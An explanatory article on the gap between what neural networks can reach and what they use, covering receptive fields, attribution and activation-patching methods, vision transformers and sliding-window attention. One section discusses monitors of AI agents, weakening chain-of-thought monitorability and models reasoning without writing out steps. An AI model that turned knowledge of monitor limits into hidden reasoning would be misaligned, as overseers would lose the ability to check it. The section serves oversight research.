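# How much of the information a neural network can reach does it use?

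## What a network can reach and what it uses

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and usually applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, while designers choose the architecture, which is the pattern of connections between units. The architecture determines which parts of the input can affect a given output.

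Measurements of image and language models usually show that a trained network's output depends mostly on a small part of the input it can reach. Much the same is true of its layers and other internal components. The size of the gap between what a network can reach and what it uses depends a good deal on how one measures it.

### The parts of a network

Units sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a unit takes input only from a small square window of the layer below, often three units by three. Stacking layers enlarges the region of the image that a unit depends on. With three-by-three windows, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5 and one in the third on 7 × 7. This region is the unit's theoretical receptive field, and no pixel outside it can change the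 unit's value. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the term effective receptive field for the part of this region that has a non-negligible effect on the unit. In many such networks, the effect fades from the centre roughly along a Gaussian, or bell, curve.

Most language models use a different design, the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, with the position left out for brevity, the vector after layer l is

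z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on each position by itself. The running sum is the residual stream. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted average of information from the current position and the ones before it. The share that goes to any one position, between 0 and 1, is its attention weight, though a large weight need not mean a large influence. A causal mask stops information from flowing backwards, so a token can affect only its own position and later ones. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once, caps the whole arrangement.

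A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, produces a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for the attention heads at each position. Later positions match against the key and receive the content in the value. This store, called the KV cache, gives later tokens access to the internal states of earlier ones, and those states can hold more information than the visible words. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary text, before they answer.

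### Reach, influence and usefulness

Reach is the set of inputs and earlier internal states that the wiring allows to affect an output, however slightly. You can find it from the architecture without running the model. Influence is how much the output changes when an input or internal state is altered, removed or replaced. Measuring it takes an experiment, and the result depends on the trained weights and the particular input. Usefulness is whether the input improves the answer.

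Text with no bearing on a question can still make a model's answers worse. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested four commercial models on BABILong, a benchmark where models answer questions about short facts, such as who went to which room or who picked up the milk, scattered through long stretches of unrelated book text. When Arjmandi kept every fact but cut enough book text to shrink the prompt to a quarter of its original length, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.325 to 0.429 (1 is perfect) and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.196 to 0.279. The scores of two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, barely changed.

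Usefulness also depends on who is doing the predicting. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, illustrate this with a text that gives a user's hashed password and then the password itself. A hash is a scrambled code, easy to compute from the password and practically impossible to reverse. In principle the hash narrows the candidates to a small number. In practice no known efficient predictor can gain anything from it. So they work with usable information, a quantity one can estimate by training one model without the extra text, training another with it, and comparing how well the two predict:

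usable information = (lowest loss without the text) − (lowest loss with the text)

Loss here is the average negative log probability the model gave to the word that came next. For the hash, the difference is zero. The quantity is a property of a whole class of models, and any one trained model may ignore text that a retrained one would use.

### Four ways of measuring use

The cheapest measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network yields it for every input at once, and Luo and colleagues used it to map receptive fields. Its weakness is that it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

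f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Such flat stretches, known as saturation, also occur in full-sized networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured saturation in Inception, an image classifier, by scaling down the pixel values of photographs and comparing the network's internal states with those for the originals. In the deepest Inception layer, with 50,176 neurons, the two differed by a cosine distance of less than 0.01 at any scaling above 0.6. To address saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight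 line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so x is credited with 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and a different baseline can give a different answer.

In a truncation test, the experimenter deletes part of the text and checks whether the model's prediction changes. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses this test to define a minimal context length, the shortest stretch of the most recent text from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and with a set margin of confidence. The method needs no access to the model's internals. But a cut made without regard to content can remove needed information as well as shorten the text. Arjmandi also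 cut BABILong prompts from the middle in this way, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.921 to 0.308 at a quarter of the original length. When the cuts spared the sentences containing the facts, the same model scored 0.950 at the same length. Fewer than 1 per cent of the blindly cut prompts still contained those sentences, so the score fell mostly because the cuts had removed the information needed to answer. Even when a short text is enough for a correct prediction, the model may still have used the rest when it had it.

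Perturbation keeps the input's length but damages its content, by shuffling words, deleting some of them or blotting out part of an image. Damaged input is unlike anything in the training data, so a model may do worse because information is missing or merely because the input is strange. O'Connor and Andreas separate these effects by training a fresh model on each kind of damaged text. They found that several manipulations that look destructive when applied only at test time remove almost no usable information. Shuffling the words within each group of three, for instance, removed 14 per cent of what the earlier text contributed to predicting the next 256 tokens. This method shows what a model could do with the text, but an overseer usually wants to know what the model already in service does with it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance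 Explanations* (2021) describes a variant that needs less computation. It mixes inputs with most of their tokens missing into ordinary training so that the model is used to them before the test, but this also changes the model under study.

Activation patching replaces internal states of a network during a run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the internal states from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the state at one layer and position with the corresponding saved state. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the swap over many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

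The direction of the swap can affect the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies a state from a clean run into a corrupted one, which tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the original state. If a result needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the result, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough to produce the result, denoising finds both, while noising only one of them leaves the output unchanged.

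Even when done in the right direction, patching detects only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. It misses anything they share, such as the fact that both are English sentences about places, and the result holds only for prompts like those tested. The choice of metric also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that a component that adds 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's initial probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

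Compensation is one of two further problems with any method that tampers with internal states. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often grew in importance and made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the recovered share at about 70 per cent, so a removal test would show only about 30 per cent of the component's original contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of several models and described it as imperfect and noisy. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that deletion switches anything on. They varied the signal of a key neuron, or pair of neurons, by degrees instead of just deleting it, and found that 52 of the 81 downstream components they examined were already counteracting it in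 the intact model, roughly in proportion to its strength. On their account, deletion only stops this counteraction. Either way, the drop after a deletion is a poor guide to how much the component was contributing.

The other problem is that a patched state may be one the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at its top gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such a state can activate pathways that stay dormant in ordinary use, and the experiment may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Researchers disagree about how common this is, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts.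 It is therefore sensible to look for several kinds of evidence together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler stand-in preserves it, and all these results hold on new examples.

### Two redundant inputs

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, and one output:

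y = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q)

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is 1. We can set both to 1 and apply the measures in turn.

| Measurement | What happens | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at p = q = 1 | Tiny changes leave y at 1 | Neither input matters |
| Remove p alone, or q alone | y stays at 1 | Neither input matters |
| Truncate, keeping only q | y stays at 1 | p is idle |
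| Remove both | y falls to 0 | Together they decide everything |
| Start from p = q = 0, restore one | y rises from 0 to 1 | Either input is enough |
| Integrated gradients from p = q = 0 | Each input gets ½ | They share the credit equally |

Every row in the table is correct, but each describes a different property of the same network. Reach, which covers both inputs, is the only one that doesn't depend on a choice of test. Removing the inputs in every possible combination would reveal the redundancy. This takes four runs with two inputs, but 2 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 30, with 100 tokens. Real experiments therefore sample a tiny fraction of the combinations and can miss redundancy that a different sample would have revealed.

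### Why the difference matters for oversight

Companies increasingly run language models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they use monitors to catch misbehaviour. The monitor is often another language model that reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading the chain of thought as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Later evidence supports the concern about fragility. Taylor and colleagues tested frontier models for the UK's AI Security Institute before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)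 links better text prediction and some architectural changes to a stronger ability to reason without writing out any steps.

An overseer therefore has reason to ask what a model could have used, or worked out, without showing it in its text. Reach gives a safe limit, because information that the wiring excludes cannot affect the output, whatever the weights or prompt. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) derives a limit of this sort on how long a chain of unseen computation can be. But such limits are loose. For a transformer with full attention, reach includes every earlier token in the context window. Measuring use can give a much tighter figure, but it holds only for the model, prompts and interventions in the experiment. After further training or on an unfamiliar prompt, the model may use an input that seemed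 unused before, just as p alone determines the toy network's output once q drops to zero.

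## Why convolutional networks see mostly the centre of their field

In a convolutional network, much of the gap between the input a unit can reach and the input that affects it follows from arithmetic. Each extra layer widens the unit's theoretical receptive field by the same number of pixels. The region that noticeably affects the unit also widens, but by less with every layer, so deeper networks use a smaller share of what they can reach. Luo and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and measured roughly the same pattern in more realistic ones. Training widens the used region, and designers can widen it further, but whether that improves performance depends a good deal on the task.

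### Counting the paths

A pixel affects a unit several layers up through paths, each of which runs through one unit per layer. Take an image that is a single row of pixels, and let every unit add up three neighbouring units in the layer below. One layer up, three pixels have one path each to a given unit. Two layers up, five pixels have paths to it, in these numbers:

1, 2, 3, 2, 1

Three layers up, seven pixels do:

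1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

If all the weights are 1 and the layers are linear, the gradient of the unit with respect to a pixel equals the number of paths from that pixel to the unit.

Sliding a window of three ones along each row and adding up the values inside it produces the next row. That window is the layer's kernel, its small grid of weights, and the sliding sum is a convolution. The gradient after n layers is therefore a convolution of n copies of the kernel. With a kernel two pixels wide, the rows are those of Pascal's triangle, which approach a bell curve as the triangle grows.

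For other kernels, Luo and colleagues turn the problem into one about probability. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and treat each weight as the probability that a random step has a certain length. Convolving two copies of the kernel gives the distribution of the sum of two independent steps, and n copies give the sum of n steps. By the central limit theorem, that sum approaches a Gaussian whose variance is n times the variance of a single step. When all k weights are equal, a single step has variance (k² − 1)/12. The standard deviation of the influence, in pixels, is therefore

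σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

and the width of the theoretical field is

n(k − 1) + 1

In one dimension, the standard deviation of the influence curve grows as √n with the number of layers n, while the receptive field grows as n, so the share of the field that the network uses shrinks as 1/√n. In a two-dimensional image, a square kernel with equal weights acts on rows and columns separately, so a pixel's influence is the product of two such curves. Similar arithmetic applies to language models that stack short attention windows.

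The proof assumes linear layers that all share one kernel, with no negative weights. A freshly initialised network breaks the last condition because its random weights scatter around zero, so the average gradient at every pixel is zero. Luo and colleagues therefore track the variance of the gradient instead. Each layer convolves the map of variances with a kernel of ones and multiplies it by a constant, so the variances take on the same Gaussian shape. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of the variance, so its curve is √2 times as wide but grows at the same rate with depth. Trained weights fit neither case exactly, so for them the Gaussian is an approximation that only measurement can check.

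### Twenty layers of 3 × 3 kernels

Twenty layers of 3 × 3 kernels give a theoretical field 41 pixels wide. With equal weights, the gradient's spread across the field has a standard deviation of √(20 × 8/12), or about 3.65 pixels, in each direction. Two standard deviations either side of the centre span 14.6 pixels, or 36 per cent of the field's width. A central square of that width covers 13 per cent of the area but holds about nine-tenths of the total gradient. Each corner pixel has one path to the unit, while the central pixel has about 140 million billion.

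The same calculation for other depths shows how the share falls:

| Layers | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) | Share of width within two standard deviations | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.83 | 66% | 44% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.58 | 49% | 24% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.65 | 36% | 13% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.16 | 26% | 7% |

For random weights, the factor of √2 raises the twenty-layer figures to about half the width and a quarter of the area.

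Choosing better weights widens the Gaussian only modestly. Luo and colleagues show that influence spreads most widely when the kernel puts equal weight on its four corners and none elsewhere. Over twenty layers, this raises the standard deviation from 3.65 pixels to about 4.5. But the Gaussian doesn't have to be centred, and a calculation that assumes typical weights can't rule out influence concentrated elsewhere in the field. If the kernel's only non-zero weight is in one corner, every layer shifts the signal the same way, and the unit ends up depending on a single pixel in the corner of its field.

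### From the formula to real networks

To test the theory, Luo and colleagues built networks of increasing depth and counted the pixels whose gradient exceeded 4.55 per cent of the central pixel's. They took the square root of that count as the size of the effective receptive field. If this size grows as the square root of depth, a log-log plot of size against depth should have a slope of 0.5, and a similar plot of the ratio of effective to theoretical size should have a slope of −0.5. They measured 0.56 and −0.43. They describe their cut-off as two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 4.55 per cent of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations. A different cut-off would change the reported sizes much more than the slopes.

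Nonlinear functions change this pattern only a little at the start of training. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere. If positive and negative inputs are equally likely and independent of the weights, this multiplies the variance by a constant at each layer. Individual measurements are rougher, because a ReLU often sets the central output to zero, which makes every gradient zero too. When Luo and colleagues averaged 100 runs with different weights and inputs, the fields of 20-layer networks were close to Gaussian.

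Skip connections make the used field smaller. They are the defining feature of residual networks, or ResNets, and let the signal pass through each block of layers or go around it. A network with D blocks has 2^D routes, so one with 17 blocks has 131,072. Most routes pass through about half the blocks. If each block has q convolutional layers, a typical route passes through about Dq/2 of them, and its field is about 71 per cent (1/√2) as wide as that of the route through every block. Luo and colleagues have no formula for the combined field of all the routes, but it must be narrower than the field of the route through every block.

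Subsampling works in the opposite direction. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output at every second position, so each step in the layers above it covers twice as many pixels. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) gives the general formula for the theoretical field:

width = 1 + sum over layers of (kernel width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

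Three layers with kernels three pixels wide reach 7 pixels at stride 1, or 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 if the first two layers have stride 2. Dilation has a similar effect because it spaces a kernel's weights apart, so that nine weights at a dilation of 4 spread over a 9 × 9 square. In a 15-layer network, Luo and colleagues replaced three layers with stride-2 layers, or with layers dilated by 2, 4 and 8. Both changes enlarged the effective field considerably, though the dilated network's field was rectangular instead of round. When the field grows this fast, the Gaussian shape takes many more layers to appear.

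### What training changes

Luo and colleagues also compared the effective fields of two residual networks before and after training. The first network sorted 32 × 32 pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. Its theoretical field was 74 × 74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the images. Its effective field grew markedly during training but still did not fill the image. The second network labelled the parts of street scenes from the CamVid dataset (semantic segmentation). Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels wide to about 150, or from about 20 to 30 per cent of the theoretical width.

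Standard random initialisation starts these networks with a narrower field than they use after training. Luo and colleagues tried starting with smaller weights in the middle of each kernel and larger ones at its edge. In a few runs on CIFAR-10 this sped up training by 30 per cent, but the benefit was not consistent.

According to *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, training fits a convolutional network's effective field to the correlations in its data. Recent work on diffusion models has tested how far that explanation holds. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, and at each step a network called the denoiser estimates the clean image. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured the gradients of one denoiser and found that each output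 pixel depended mostly on nearby input pixels. The patch that held 50, 75 or 95 per cent of the total sensitivity grew with the amount of noise, so the same trained weights have a wider field on a noisy image than on a nearly clean one.

Researchers disagree about where this locality comes from. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) surveys work by Kamb and Ganguli, who start from the architecture. They derive a formula for the best denoiser that uses only a small neighbourhood and treats every part of the image alike. With the neighbourhood size calibrated for each noise level, the formula predicts with high accuracy what trained convolutional models generate. The new images are mosaics of patches from the training set.

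According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues attribute the locality mainly to the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so the best estimate of a noisy pixel draws on its neighbours even if the network could use the whole image. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* adds that other correlations can produce a field that is far from local, and proposes a training method that changes the locality by suppressing some of them.

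The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence favours a mixture. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's constraints with a locality calculated from the data. The architecture also contributes more than locality. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) trained denoisers on 1,000 images and varied details such as the number of channels and how the network pads image edges. The generated images changed, and they lost their sharpness when the number of channels was different. Neither the data nor the denoiser's locality could explain this alone.

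A comparison outside image generation also suggests that the architecture is responsible. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studied models that predict an unknown function's value at a new point from a set of observed points. It measured the share of each model's gradient energy that came from within a distance of 1 of the new point, where a share near 1 means that the model works locally. The convolutional models stayed local across the benchmarks, while the paper's own models had narrow or wide fields depending on the task. On one benchmark, made of sawtooth waves, five of the other models had learned only to predict the average, so they had no gradient to measure and their results don't show how wide their fields could be.

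### Does a wider field help?

Many designers have assumed that a network with a larger receptive field should perform better. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, tested this on nine ResNet-family networks designed in the mid-2010s. They averaged gradients over many bird photographs, input at 224 pixels wide, kept only the positive gradients, and fitted a Gaussian to the result. Five of the nine networks show the pattern. The standard deviations here are averages of the horizontal and vertical fits.

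| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Theoretical width (pixels) | Fitted standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1,451 | 60 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 427 | 60 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 971 | 77 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy is the share of them for which a network's top-ranked label is correct. Accuracy did not vary consistently with either the effective or the theoretical width of the field. ResNet-34 had the widest effective field of the nine networks and the second-lowest accuracy, though its field was also the poorest match to a Gaussian. ResNet-152 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 were almost equally accurate and had the same effective width, but their theoretical widths were very different.

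The table also contradicts the √n rule. Going from 50 layers to 152 more than tripled the theoretical field but made the effective field slightly narrower. Luo and colleagues' analysis of skip connections predicts that the effective field still grows with depth, only more slowly. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that very deep residual networks behave like a collection of shallower ones, so the added layers do little to extend the paths that most affect the output.

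The "dead pixels" of the title are a finer irregularity inside the field. When a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its successive positions overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel along a row falls inside two windows and the rest inside one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall inside four windows and their neighbours inside two or one. Several such layers together produce a checkerboard pattern. Kim and colleagues found that some pixels in it contribute far less to the final output than the pixels right beside them, whatever the image.

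Kim and colleagues removed most of the checkerboard by padding the kernels to an even width. On an ordinary classification task, where the object fills the frame, accuracy then fell by between 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points in the three networks they tested. They suggest that ignoring some pixels acts as a mild form of regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on any one detail. But the padding helped a great deal when the network had to find a tiny, randomly placed 8 × 8 patch and tell whether it was black or red. On that task, ResNet-101 passed 90 per cent accuracy after about 10 rounds of training instead of 28.

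### How little of an image is enough

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 kernels with 1 × 1 kernels, so that no unit could depend on more than a small square patch of the image. The resulting networks, called BagNets, score every patch separately for each category and average the scores. Every pixel can still contribute to the answer, but the network can't use any arrangement of parts larger than a patch.

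A BagNet limited to patches of 17 × 17 pixels put the correct category among its top five guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. With 33 × 33 patches, which each cover about 2 per cent of the image, the score rose to 87.6 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for an unrestricted ResNet-50. The BagNets often recognised a tench, a type of fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because many of the tench photographs show an angler holding up the catch.

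This shows that local detail is enough for most of ImageNet. A network with a wider field may still use it, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks do. They scrambled photographs into textures, which kept the local features but destroyed the overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a network from 2014, dropped only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. They also masked image patches one at a time and then all together. If a network treats patches independently, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, the effects added up less closely, so these networks did combine information over longer distances.

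In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Glaszner and Zach (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in medical imaging. They trained diffusion models to reconstruct scans from incomplete measurements, using a standard network and three successively smaller versions of it. The images were 320 pixels wide, and the full-sized network had a theoretical field of more than 640 pixels, enough that every pixel can affect every other. The smaller versions had fields of 331, 143 and 49 pixels. On the kind of scan the models had trained on, the smallest network did almost as well as the largest. On unfamiliar scans, such as brain images for a model trained on knees, the smaller networks usually did better. In fat-suppressed knee images, the larger ones added fine lines that weren't there.

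When Glaszner and Zach used the same models to generate scans from scratch, the two smallest produced plausible local tissue but failed to arrange it into a convincing knee or chest. In reconstruction, the measurements already fix the overall layout, so the network only has to fill in detail. A narrow field even helps there, because it keeps the network from imposing the anatomy of its training set on a different part of the body. Without measurements, the network has to produce the layout itself, which requires a wider field.

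### Larger kernels

The formula for σ suggests widening the used field by enlarging the kernels instead of adding layers, because the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the kernel's width but only as the square root of depth. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* with a network called RepLKNet. They measured how large a region around the centre of a 1,024 × 1,024 image is needed to account for a given share of the total contribution to the central unit of the last layer.

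| Network | Area holding 50% of the contribution | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet, 13 × 13 kernels | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31 × 31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that extra depth does little to enlarge the effective field, and the first column supports them. The second column supports them less clearly, since the 51 additional layers of ResNet-152 enlarged the outer region by half. Larger kernels had a far greater effect on both measures.

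The benefit of larger kernels depended on the task. Going from 3 × 3 kernels to kernels of up to 31 × 31 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1 to 83.1 per cent, and nearly all of that gain had come by 13 × 13. On ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark with 150 categories, the score for overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 46.1 to 49.2 and was still rising at the largest size. A network needs to see the surroundings of a grey patch to decide whether it is road or wall, whereas a photograph of a single object contains many local clues to what the object is. The larger kernels also made the network rely more on shape and less on texture, and added about 10 per cent to its parameters, so the size of the field may not explain all of the improvement.

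Larger kernels do not always improve performance. Ding and colleagues put 13 × 13 kernels into a small network, MobileNet V2, and accuracy rose from 71.8 to 72.5 per cent. In a version without skip connections, the same change cut accuracy from 68.7 to 54.0 per cent. They suggest that very wide kernels blur fine detail unless skip connections preserve it. A later network, SLaK, replaced each very large kernel with a pair of long, thin ones, 51 × 5 and 5 × 51. Its designers had found that RepLKNet's performance levelled off as its kernels grew beyond 31 pixels, according to *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023).

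More recent results favour moderate kernels. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) combined kernels of 7, 9 and 11 pixels, and then tried larger ones. In a version with about 15 million parameters, kernels of 27, 29 and 31 pixels scored 81.8 per cent on ImageNet, against 82.7 per cent for the smaller set, and needed more computation. Wang and Xi argue that a pixel's influence should fall off smoothly from the centre, as in a Gaussian, and that this matters more than width. They compare their 30-million-parameter model, which scores 84.2 per cent, with SLaK, which has a field of similar size but less regular shape and scores 82.5 per cent.

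That second comparison is weak evidence for the claim about shape, because the two networks differ in many other ways. For example, UniConvNet contains deformable convolutions, whose sampling positions depend on the image. The test with larger kernels in the same network is better controlled. It shows that a wider field can lower ImageNet accuracy, but it doesn't show whether this happens because the field's shape is irregular or because large kernels are harder to train.

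### Vision transformers

A vision transformer does not have this restriction. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and exchanges information among them using attention without a causal mask, so every patch can affect every other from the first layer. Any locality must come from training or from the residual stream, which carries each patch's own information to later layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, measured how far each attention head reaches by its attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention weights. In the lowest layers, some heads attended across the whole image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches, much as an early convolutional layer does. Attention distance increased with depth.

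Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, repeated the measurement on 5,000 images and found the same mixture of local and global heads in the low layers, while all the heads in the highest layers were global. The mixture depended on the amount of training data. Models first trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, had local heads in their early layers. The two largest models did not develop these heads when trained on ImageNet alone, and they performed much worse. Convolutional networks have locality built in, but these transformers needed a great deal of data to learn it.

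Attention weights do not necessarily show how much each input affects the output, so Raghu and colleagues also computed gradients. The transformers had larger effective fields than ResNets in the low layers, and these fields became much more global about halfway up. Each position still depended strongly on its own patch, but most of that dependence disappeared when they measured the output of attention before it was added to the residual stream. The gradient map of a vision transformer therefore has a bright spot at the centre even where attention covers the whole image.

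Later measurements also indicate that training creates much of the pattern. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found a wider effective field in a large pretrained transformer than in a smaller one, but no difference between the two before training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained vision transformers on retinal waves, the patterns of activity that sweep across the eye before birth. Receptive fields grew from layer to layer in the trained models but hardly grew in the untrained ones.

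If early layers work partly on nearby patches, much of the all-to-all exchange may be unnecessary. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* with a network called VECA. Each patch reads from a small set of C "core" vectors instead of from other patches, and the cores read from all the patches and from each other. With N patches, this takes 2NC + C² interactions per layer instead of N². A 512 × 512 image has 1,024 patches, so eight cores need about 16,400 interactions, while full attention needs just over a million.

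With eight cores, or 1.6 per cent of the interactions, VECA kept 95.7 per cent of the full-attention model's score on PASCAL VOC, a segmentation benchmark. It lost more on ADE20K, scoring 44.5 against the full-attention model's 50.9. With 64 cores, it scored 50.7 on ADE20K, and its ImageNet accuracy was 82.2 per cent against 82.3. Song and colleagues trained all these models to imitate a full-attention network from a larger family, DINOv3, so the results don't show that VECA could learn equally good representations without such a teacher. Any patch can still affect any other, but the information now takes two layers to get there and has to pass through the cores.

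## Passing information through stacked attention windows

Language models can also save computation by limiting what each position attends to directly. With full attention, every new token attends to all the tokens before it, so each one requires more computation than the last. Sliding-window attention caps this computation by letting a position attend only to the W most recent positions, including its own. Information from further back has to pass through the tokens in between, moving to a later token in one layer and from there to a token further on in the next.

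Designers usually give the reach of L stacked layers, each with a window of W tokens, as L × W tokens. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to calculate a "theoretical attention span" of about 131,000 tokens for a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-token window. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives the exact distance as L(W − 1), or 131,040 tokens for Mistral 7B, because a window of W positions spans W − 1 steps. The model's listed context length was only 8,192 tokens, or two windows. A later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, extended the context to 32,000 tokens but dropped sliding windows, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024).

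### The cost of each hop

In MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the range a model uses is proportional to the window size W, however many layers it has. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) works through the argument and gives dilution and residual connections as the reasons.

Averaging dilutes a token's influence. If every position gives equal weight to the W positions in its window, each layer averages the averages of the layer below. This is the same repeated convolution as in an image network, so the token's influence approaches a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.29W√L after L layers. The blog post takes that standard deviation as the effective range.

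That step doesn't work for a language model. An image kernel extends equally in all directions, so the Gaussian stays centred on the unit, but a causal window extends only backwards, so each layer shifts the centre back by half a window on average. With Mistral 7B's dimensions, the curve would be centred about 65,500 tokens back, with a standard deviation of about 6,700. Such a model would depend on text from the middle of its reach and almost ignore the latest sentence, which no useful language model does. The dilution is still real, because no single token would have more than about one part in 17,000 of the total influence.

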